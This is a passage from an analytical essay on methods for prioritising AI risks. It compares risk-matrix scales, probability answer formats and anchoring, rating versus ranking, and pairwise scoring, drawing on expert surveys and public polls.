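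Other comparisons are even harder to defend. On this scale, a data breach affecting two million people counts as severe, and so does a disaster that kills several hundred thousand. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They borrowed from the best existing frameworks they could find and suggest a separate study to agree on better equivalents.

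These mismatches matter more because experts were instructed, according to MIT FutureTech, to use the highest severity level if a risk could cause several types of harm. The area with the most easily reached threshold can therefore decide the rating. An expert who followed the rubric literally could rate a risk as severe because of data breaches alone, and a risk that did severe harm in all ten areas would get the same rating.

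Experts may have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe is not a 21.5% chance of a million deaths. Some may have pictured a pandemic, others a financial crash or a worldwide loss of trust in information. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some concentrated on financial losses because those were easier to estimate. One participant also asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

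The money column has a more basic flaw, which is a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels. During the pilot, the researchers raised the starting point for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level. A risk that causes $10 billion of damage a year would reach that total in five years.

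An expert who sees a 20% chance of a loss in this gap has to round it up or down. Rounding up instead of down adds 20 percentage points to their estimated chance of catastrophe and 0.2 to their mean severity. That 0.2 is four times the difference between the first and fifth risks in the ranking. The researchers knew about the gap but decided that a sixth level wouldn't add enough precision to justify the extra effort for experts. Extending the severe level to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

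The rubric did not cover harm to AI systems, so experts rating "AI welfare" had to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### The case for coarse scales

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices keep risk workshops on track, produce timely results and start discussions that can be more valuable than the ratings. Level names also give people from different professions a common vocabulary, and they let an expert call a harm "severe" without pretending to know whether it would kill 3,000 people or 4,000.

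Julian Talbot also objects that critics study matrices without the information people put into them. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug. This is a fair point about Cox's proofs, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does. However, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, also found biases in the inputs, with industry ratings clustered towards the middle for likelihood and systematically too high for consequences.

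Krisper recommends replacing matrices with numerical estimates that include ranges of uncertainty. This would stop very different risks from sharing a rating. However, he accepts that numerical methods can also leave out important factors, and that people may wait years to learn whether an estimate was any good. Both problems are serious for AI. A coarse scale seems adequate for separating trivial risks from grave ones, but much less so for ranking the grave ones.

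### Improving a coarse scale

A logarithmic scale, where each level is the same multiple of the one below, is an improvement. If each step up in likelihood or severity means five times as much, a group can compare risks by expected harm by adding their two level numbers. A risk at likelihood 4 and severity 2 then has roughly the same expected harm as one at likelihood 2 and severity 4. The comparison is still rough, because the expected harm of two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of up to 25.

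Each money level in the study's rubric is 100 times the one below it, up to the gap. The death levels are less regular because "severe" runs from 100 deaths to a million. Splitting that level at 10,000 deaths would make the steps even but add a sixth level.

People also need to notice when each level is a multiple of the one below. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about imaginary flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.6 out of 18 risk comparisons right on average, not significantly more than the 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph. In the second, everyone learned that each level was five times the one before. Those who saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 scored 7.6, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625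 scored 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the labels. Making the cells larger towards the top of the scale helped much less.

Colouring a risk matrix may bias people's decisions. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that this bias was strongest among the most numerate people. They recommend leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

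Another improvement is to have raters spread points over the levels, as in the MIT and Queensland study. Averaging the levels can still hide a small chance of catastrophe, so that chance should be reported separately.

The chance of catastrophe is not enough on its own either. A 1% chance of killing 1.1 million people counts towards it, but a 30% chance of killing 900,000 does not, although the second has about 25 times the expected deaths. A group can deal with this by publishing the whole distribution and calculating expected harm with several plausible death tolls for each level. If the same risks come first every time, the coarse levels have little effect on which risks the group puts first. If the order changes, the group needs to ask its experts how bad they think the worst outcomes would be.

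### Official and company thresholds

The British register follows some of this advice. Its likelihood bands rise by about a factor of five, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, describes logarithmic scales for both likelihood and impact. Comparisons across the register still need care because officials judge malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. At the same yearly rate, an attack with a 4% chance over two years would have nearly a 10% chance over five, which would move it up a band.

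Officials also seem to have changed how they combine different harms. In the 2023 method, they scored each risk from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact and combined the scores, whereas the 2026 guide describes overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences. The difference could be large, since a risk that scored 5 for human welfare and 0 for everything else would get 0.7 from a simple average and 5 from a rule that takes the highest score.

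Frameworks also use different words for similar levels of harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the register rates a cyberattack with up to 200 deaths as "moderate", the third of its five levels. In the MIT and Queensland rubric, 150 deaths would be "severe", the fourth.

AI itself is mostly outside the British matrix. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it by a different method. Officials do, however, consider how AI could worsen other risks such as cyberattacks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentary answer by the minister Dan Jarvis, describes a separate government register of AI risks that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems.

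AI developers often use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define tiers of risk by what their models can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. OpenAI set two thresholds in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, "high" and "critical". In biology, a model reached "high" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

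Developers can test for such abilities now, without estimating the chance of a disaster. But a threshold is a very coarse scale, because a model that only just crosses it gets the same label as one that far exceeds it. Thresholds also do little to help rank risks. If a model crosses one for biology and another for hacking, the developer knows that both need safeguards but not which is the greater danger.

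Setting a threshold also requires judgements about severity. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Treating these as equivalent implies very roughly $100 million per victim, about a thousand times the figure implied at the start of the catastrophic level in the MIT and Queensland rubric.

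## Asking for probabilities: answer formats and anchoring

A group that ranks risks by expected harm has to estimate how likely each disaster is, whereas a developer who applies a capability threshold does not. For the most serious risks, the form of the question can change the estimate greatly.

### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate toward it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they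 are shown and adjust too little.

The basic anchoring effect has held up well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found large effects. For instance, people gave much lower estimates of Mount Everest's height after reading that it was more than 2,000 feet than after reading that it was less than 45,500 feet. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people happen to notice. Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little sign that a number in a restaurant's name changes what people expect to pay there.

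Numbers in a questionnaire are usually the stronger kind of anchor, because people have to read them to answer. Saeri and colleagues left figures such as a percentage of GDP out of their description of "pragmatic mitigations", partly to avoid anchoring the experts.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. It later showed the same sample ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn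 becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them for the chance of extinction again, this time by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters, percentage | Experts, percentage | Public, percentage | Public, "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

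The public's median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and its median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In a population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The first figure would put AI near the top of almost any list of dangers, and the second would put it below many ordinary accidents.

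The two medians did keep roughly the same proportion to each other, with AI's at 40% of the total in the first survey and 50% in the second. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that changing the format may distort a ranking less if every risk gets the same format. The distortion is greatest when a group compares a risk with a fixed threshold, or with another risk that people judged in a different way.

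The result may mean that asking for percentages raises people's estimates. A percentage question brings to mind whole numbers from 1 to 99, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 2% or 5% without intending a chance of one in 50 or one in 20. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, takes this possibility seriously. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had said she was optimistic about AI before putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

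The examples may instead have pulled people's answers down. Someone who has just read the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president may choose a similarly low number. The institute tested this by removing the least likely examples, and several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or just trying to convey that the risk was tiny. It is therefore unclear whether the "1 in X" answers reflect people's real beliefs any better than the percentages did.

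The experiment can't separate these readings, because the second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review, reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". If odds feel more alarming, people may give smaller odds to express the same level of worry. That would move answers in the direction the institute found, although this effect seems far too weak to account for a factor of 750,000 by itself.

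### Would experts change their answers too?

When Karger gave that interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. One of its staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought both groups would probably be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on extinction and superforecasters are more used to working with odds. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how much smaller the effect would be. If it were a thousand times smaller for experts than for the public, it would still cut their 3% estimate for AI by a factor of 600, to 1 in 20,000.

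AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, doubts that respondents who write 5% mean something tiny. Its *FAQ* argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of those answers stood for minuscule chances too. The first argument looks weaker given the public survey, in which the median did drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

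Their best evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had thought little about them. If a few reminders of low probabilities were enough to reduce the estimates, the first group's should have been lower, since some of its members should already have come across such reminders. But people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide any such reduction.

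The organisers knew of only one study that had found the effect, so it would be rash to divide expert forecasts by 600,000. It would also be rash to treat 3% as a measurement. The institute's newer panel of AI experts is the right place to settle the matter, and staff said in 2025 that they were building tests of wording and format into it.

### Points spread over five levels

The experts in the MIT and Queensland study also answered in percentages, and partition dependence could have raised their figures for catastrophe. An even split of their 100 points over the five severity levels gives each level 20. If an expert believes that a risk has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but leans 30% of the way towards an even split, the expert writes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

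| Believed chance of catastrophe | Stated chance, leaning 10% | Stated chance, leaning 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

This may explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with pragmatic mitigations, but the explanation is untested. With a lean of 25%, even experts who thought catastrophe impossible would answer 5%, since 25% of 20 points is 5. The average lean can't have been much more than 35%, at least for competitive dynamics, because that risk received 7% with mitigations and 35% of 20 points is already 7.

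Such a floor could also reflect what the experts actually believed, especially as $100 billion of damage counted as a catastrophe. Or a worried minority may have produced it, because the figures are means. If one expert in ten writes 50% and the rest write 0%, the mean is 5%. The study's public data could help test whether experts tended to split their points evenly. That habit looks more likely if most experts gave the mildest risks about 5 points than if most gave 0 and a few gave 50.

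The explanation affects how to interpret the gaps between risks. With mitigations, dangerous capabilities received 12% and competitive dynamics 7%, so by these estimates the first is less than twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. If every expert leaned 30% towards an even split, their underlying beliefs would average about 8.6% and 1.4%, a sixfold difference. The order would stay the same, but only because this example assumes an equal lean for both risks.

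People rely more on an anchor when they know less, so its effect may well differ between risks. Suppose the anchor is 20%, and experts state a weighted average of the anchor and the probability they believe. If they believe a familiar risk has a 6% chance of catastrophe and give the anchor 10% of the weight, they will state 7.4%. If they believe an unprecedented risk has a 1% chance and give the anchor 40% of the weight, they will state 8.6%. The unprecedented risk then ranks higher, even though the experts believe it is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

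A group could test for this by giving half its experts the five levels and asking the other half a yes-or-no question about catastrophe. The even share in a yes-or-no question is 50%, so the expert who believes 1% and leans 30% towards the even share would write 15.7%, compared with 6.7% on the five levels. If the two halves gave about the same answer, it would be hard to argue that experts lean that strongly.

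### Wording effects among AI researchers

AI Impacts has used split samples for years, and its results show that small changes of wording can shift forecasts a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable. If an occupation is a set of tasks, the second milestone can't come after the first. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Even if an occupation is more than its tasks, as some people argue, it is hard to see how that could add 69 years.

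The researchers also tend to expect slower progress when they state a probability for a given year than when they name the year for a given probability, even though both formats describe the same beliefs.

The effects on extinction questions were smaller. AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of three wordings: the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the chance that they do so within 100 years, and the chance that human inability to control AI causes such an outcome. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. The third should have been no higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity. Mentioning a particular cause may have raised estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding may also explain part of the difference, because when many people answer 5% or 10%,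 a slight change of opinion can move the median from one to the other.

AI Impacts concludes that researchers' concern is robust, since the median was at least 5% under every wording. That is fair if the question is whether researchers take the danger seriously. It is less comforting for a ranking, where a factor of two could easily decide which risk comes first. All three wordings also called for a percentage, so their agreement reveals nothing about what the same people would write in odds. (AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.)

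The same survey provides an indirect check on the even-split explanation. In another question, researchers divided 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, close to the answers to the yes-or-no questions. If researchers held the same beliefs throughout and leaned 30% toward an even split, their yes-or-no answers should have been 9 points higher than their five-outcome answers. This is weak evidence against a strong lean among AI researchers, because the questions differed in more than their number of categories.

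### Forecasting the world or forecasting the panel

A dispute in 2025 showed that experts and survey designers can also lose track of what a percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

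Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Panellists who expected less had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have made that much progress look like the minimum. The institute's staff answered that panellists were picking the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The objection to the design still holds, because a fourth scenario below "slow" would probably have drawn some answers away from the other three.

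Bouchard also spotted a more basic problem, which was that the institute had presented expected vote shares as probabilities. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

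In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows that the same beliefs can produce different answers depending on the question and the scoring rule. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If asked for the probability of rapid progress, the expert should answer 23%. If asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", the expert should give the expected share, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, when the institute penalises squared errors, as it did. If it penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert thinks most likely.

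Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suspects that many people instead gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report's interpretation would be correct only for those people, and only by accident.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Karger defended the design, partly because the question can be scored in 2030 from the panel's votes, even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger added that none of the report's main findings depended on this question, and titotal accepted that it was one of 18 questions. Scoring is an advantage, but one question can't measure both what experts believe about AI and what they believe about each other. titotal recommended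 asking for each person's own probability first and adding separate questions about the panel.

Later work by the institute's researchers comes closer to this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios but asked for each person's own probabilities. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61.4% on average. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that there is AI that matches top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert's answer was 80%. This is a true probability that the institute can score, but it is still a forecast of the panel's verdict.

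### Choosing a format

Percentages work well enough when most answers will fall between about 5% and 95%. For chances below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* favours frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, because percentages need awkward decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, since readers easily mistake 1 in 2,000 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. An online form can avoid much of this trouble by translating answers as people type them, so that someone who enters 2% sees "2 in 100, or 1 in 50" and can change the answer before moving on.

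Instructions should explain the low end of the scale as well as the middle. Respondents to the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) read that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not, that anything lower means it is more likely not to happen, and that 0% means it is certain not to happen. These instructions are clear, but they don't help respondents choose between 10% and 0.01%, the choice that matters most for catastrophes.

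Reference events can help if they cover the whole range and the same period as the forecast. The lightning example gives lifetime odds. Over five years, about a sixteenth of an 80-year life, the chance is closer to 1 in 5 million. An expert who judges a five-year AI risk against the lifetime figure is comparing it with something 16 times too likely.

The choice of examples is itself a possible anchor, so it is worth testing. A group can randomly give each expert one of four versions of a single question:

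| Answer format | Examples of fairly common events | Examples of remote events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Dying in a car accident over a lifetime, 1% | Dying from lightning over a lifetime, 0.0003% |
| "1 in X" | The same event, 1 in 100 | The same event, 1 in 300,000 |

If answers differ mainly between the rows, the format is responsible, and if they differ mainly between the columns, the examples are. The institute's public survey lacked this comparison. A panel of 272 would give 68 people per version, enough to detect a tenfold difference if opinions are not too scattered. Everybody should answer the question used for this test, because splitting a panel of 34 four ways would leave eight or nine people per version.

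Splitting the sample shows whether the format affects people's answers, but not which format is more accurate. To find that out, the organisers need questions with known answers. Karger suggests asking about rare causes of death, such as lightning or a falling fridge, for which researchers can check the estimates against records. An early experiment led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov found that some ways of asking produced more accurate low probabilities, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experiment had covered only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up.

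Until there is better evidence, a group that gets different answers from two formats should publish both and check whether its decision depends on which one it uses. If the risk from AI-enabled bioweapons justifies spending the next million dollars at a probability of either 3% or 0.01%, the group can decide without settling which format is better. If the spending is justified only at 3%, surveying more people won't resolve the problem, because a larger sample makes each format's estimate more precise but doesn't show which format is more accurate.

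## Rating every risk or choosing the top few

An expert who can't tell a 3% chance from a 0.01% chance may still be sure that one risk is worse than another. Organisers can therefore ask experts to compare risks instead of giving a figure for each one. There are four common ways to ask, and each leaves out some of what the expert believes.

| Question | What it records | What it discards | Work for 24 risks |
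|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each risk | How serious each risk is on a fixed scale | Which of two equally rated risks should come first | 24 ratings |
| Rank them all | The full order | The size of the gaps, and whether any risk is large | One list of 24 |
| Pick the top three | Which risks make the cut | The order of the three, and every difference among the other 21 | 3 choices |
| Compare pairs | Which risk in each pair is worse | How much worse it is, and whether either risk is large | Up to 276 choices |

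Ranking, picking and comparing risks are all forced choices, so an expert can favour one risk only at the expense of another. These methods separate the risks, but even the top one could be small.

### When everything is important

Ratings have the opposite weakness, because people can give every item a high score. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which Americans rated the importance of several goals for AI policy. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Slightly less than half rated competing with China as highly, so the ratings did separate it from the other goals. But a government that could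 pursue only one goal could not tell from these ratings which of the top two to choose.

Some people may give high ratings to avoid a hard choice. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, studied 466 American adults' views on which qualities are desirable in children. Earlier research had found that ratings and rankings led to different conclusions about which values go together. They suspected that the difference came from people who rated all the qualities as highly and equally desirable. When they removed those people, the results from ratings looked much like those usually obtained from rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method.

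That conclusion assumes that the people removed from the data had preferences but avoided the effort of working them out. Someone who values two qualities equally answers honestly by rating them the same, and a ranking would force that person to invent a difference.

Choosing between rating and ranking may also affect a group's overall order less than it affects the links between values. Alwin and Krosnick's earlier comparison, *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that ratings and rankings put the qualities in a similar order for the whole sample, although the links between the qualities differed. One possible reason is that people who give everything the same high rating narrow the gaps between the means without changing the order. Suppose six experts rate weapons at 80 and fraud at 75, while four others rate everything at 95. The means are 86 and 83, so the gap shrinks from 5 points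 to 3 but weapons still ranks first. The order could change if a separate panel rated each risk, as in the MIT and Queensland study, because one panel might have more of these uniformly high raters than another.

The later paper *Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences*, which analyses a Dutch survey on what people want from work, reports that earlier comparisons of ratings and rankings had produced mixed results. Some groups of people with similar preferences appeared under both methods, but others appeared under only one. All of this research concerns personal values, so it's only indirect evidence about how experts judge AI risks.

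### Seven risks, four results

An invented example shows how much the results of the four methods can differ. A panel of experts rates seven risks from 0 to 100. Every expert rates risk X at 80. Half of them rate A, B and C at 90 and D, E and F at 10, and the other half do the reverse. Every expert therefore ranks X fourth.

| | Mean rating | Mean rank | Share of experts with it in their top three | Share of pairwise comparisons won |
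|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Each of the other six | 50 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

(Where an expert rates two risks equally, the table splits the ranks and the wins evenly.)

Although the experts' beliefs stay the same, X comes first by mean rating and last by top-three votes. Mean ranks and pairwise comparisons produce a seven-way tie.

If the organisers had allowed four picks instead of three, every expert would have chosen X, and 50% would have chosen each of the other risks. This small change to the form would have moved X from last place to first.

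Whether X deserves priority depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose they measure how much harm the group could prevent by working on each risk, and only one half of the panel is right, but nobody knows which. Working on A, B and C would prevent either 270 or 30 units of harm, an average of 150. Working on X, A and D would prevent 180 whichever half is right. On those assumptions, a top-three question leaves out X, the one risk the group should certainly work on. If the ratings mostly express mood, the difference between 80 and 90 means much less, and the case for X is weaker.

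### From pairwise choices to scores

Comparing two risks is easier than ranking 24. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as useful where people can put things in order but struggle to give them well-calibrated scores. Many AI risks fit this description. Risk assessors have used the method elsewhere too. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) cites an experiment that used it to gather expert judgements about aircraft wiring.

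The usual way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each risk a positive score and assumes that:

chance that A beats B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

Suppose 30 experts compare three risks. They choose A over B and B over C by 20 to 10 each, and A over C by 24 to 6. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4+2) = 20/30, 2/(2+1) = 20/30 and 4/(4+1) = 24/30. Scores of 40, 20 and 10 fit equally well, because only the ratios matter. The model therefore can't show whether all three risks are trivial.

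*Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), which ranks AI image generators using more than 2 million votes, explains that no general formula gives the scores directly, so a computer finds them by repeated correction. In one common version, every score starts at 1. For each risk, the computer divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two current scores, adds up the results, and divides the risk's total wins by that total. For A, this gives 44 / (30/2 + 30/2), or about 1.47. B gets 1 and C gets 0.53, a ratio of roughly 2.8 to 1.9 to 1. A second round gives 3.5 to 2.0 to 1, and the ratio approaches 4 to 2 to 1 with further rounds.

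The scores measure how consistently experts choose one risk over another, so A's score can be four times C's without A being four times as bad. If all 30 experts thought A was very slightly worse than B, A would win 30 to 0 and the ratio of A's score to B's would tend towards infinity. If 20 experts thought A was a thousand times worse and 10 thought B was slightly worse, A's score would be only twice B's.

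The method also needs many answers, because 24 risks form 276 pairs. That is too many for one person, but the model can combine answers from people who saw different pairs. If 272 experts each compared 20 pairs, every pair would get about 20 answers. The order of presentation may influence the choice, so organisers should randomise it, as *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) did when using an AI model to compare pairs of answers.

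Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. Experts see a small set of risks, perhaps four, and choose the most and least serious. Four risks form six pairs, and these two choices settle the order of five, leaving only the middle two risks unordered. Eighteen sets of four can show each of 24 risks three times. The simplest score is the number of times experts choose a risk as most serious minus the number of times they choose it as least serious, divided by the number of times it appears. This method prevents experts from calling every risk serious, but like other forced choices, it doesn't show whether the leading risk is large.

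Members of the public have already compared AI concerns in pairs. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to take note of the results of the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, an exercise on which risks from language models mattered most to people. According to the Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization*, participants saw two endings to a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of when making AI safe for the public, chose one, and could add their own. Letting participants add endings partly solves the problem of risks missing from the list, but a late addition will usually be compared fewer times, so its score will be less certain.

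### What the MIT and Queensland experts picked

Saeri and colleagues considered asking for a full ranking but decided against it because they thought ranking 24 risks would be hard work and produce a noisy order near the bottom. Picking a top three also resembles how officials must choose between competing priorities. In the pilot, experts found it artificial to rank risks beyond the top few. These are good reasons not to ask for 24 ranks, but they don't rule out asking experts to put their three picks in order, which would have taken a few more seconds.

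| Risk | Experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Nearly three-quarters of the experts left even the most popular risk out of their top three. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the experts, and the most popular one was chosen by a little more than twice that share. The gap of about 5 percentage points between first and fifth place is small enough to be due to chance in a panel of this size. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus.

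The 73% of experts who left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three may still have been worried about them. An expert who considered this risk grave, but three others slightly graver, would have left it out, just as everyone left out X in the invented panel. The severity ratings capture this concern, since specialists gave the risk a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual.

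The results of the two questions differ most strikingly for "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people trusting AI systems too much or becoming emotionally dependent on them. It ranked 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have stood out especially, or that experts cared about harms that the severity rubric did not fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible, because none of the rubric's ten areas covers loneliness, emotional dependence or weaker social ties.

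The difference may also come from who answered, since only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity. If people tend to pick their own subjects as top concerns, overreliance has an advantage over competitive dynamics, which had 68 specialists and tied for first by severity but missed the top five concerns. But the number of specialists can't fully explain the ranking, because weapons and cyberattacks were the top concern even though 15 other risks had more than their 84 specialists.

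Researchers could use the study's public data to distinguish between these explanations. They could look at the experts who rated the severity of both overreliance and, say, dangerous capabilities, and who picked exactly one of the two as a top concern. If many picked overreliance despite rating it less severe, the two questions must have produced different answers from the same people. If most picked the risk they had rated more severe, the difference in who answered would be the more likely cause.

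### AI in the Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses both types of question to rank AI against wars, recessions and natural disasters. The Forum surveyed people from business, government, universities and other organisations about 33 global risks. In one question, 1,302 people picked the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. In another, 1,105 people rated how severe the risks would be over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged their scores.

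| Risk | Picked as most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd (8%) | 4th | 1st |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and trade wars) | 1st (18%) | 1st | 19th |

AI rises from 30th over the shorter time horizon to 5th over the longer one, which the World Economic Forum points out is the largest rise between the two periods. AI could therefore be called a top-ten risk or one of the least serious on the list, depending on the period. The form of the question was the same for both, so the time horizon can matter at least as much as the choice between rating every risk and picking the top few.

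The Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as distant, or as part of other risks such as disinformation and war. The first explanation fits AI's rise over the ten-year horizon, but not its 8th place for 2026, the nearest period. The second doesn't explain 8th place either, because overlap with other risks should have taken votes away from AI when respondents could pick only one.

A simpler explanation is that AI needed very few votes to rank 8th. Four per cent of 1,302 is about 52 people, and an even spread over 33 risks would have given each about 3%. A small group that expected an AI crisis in 2026 could put AI in the top ten, while everyone else's low severity scores kept its average down. Risk X was almost the reverse case. Everybody considered it serious, but nobody put it in their top three. The questions also differed, since one was about which crisis was most likely and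 the other about how bad each risk would be. Someone could expect AI to cause a crisis soon and still think a war would do more damage.

### Public polls on AI

Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, shows an even wider gap between picking and rating. Only 2% picked AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 2% put it second. The cost of living led with 29%. Yet 39% thought AI would do humanity more harm than good, while 38% expected it to be helpful.

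Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April to name the most important issue in their own words. The results did not list AI, although they listed some issues named by less than half a per cent of voters. In the same poll, 54% had an unfavourable view of AI technology.

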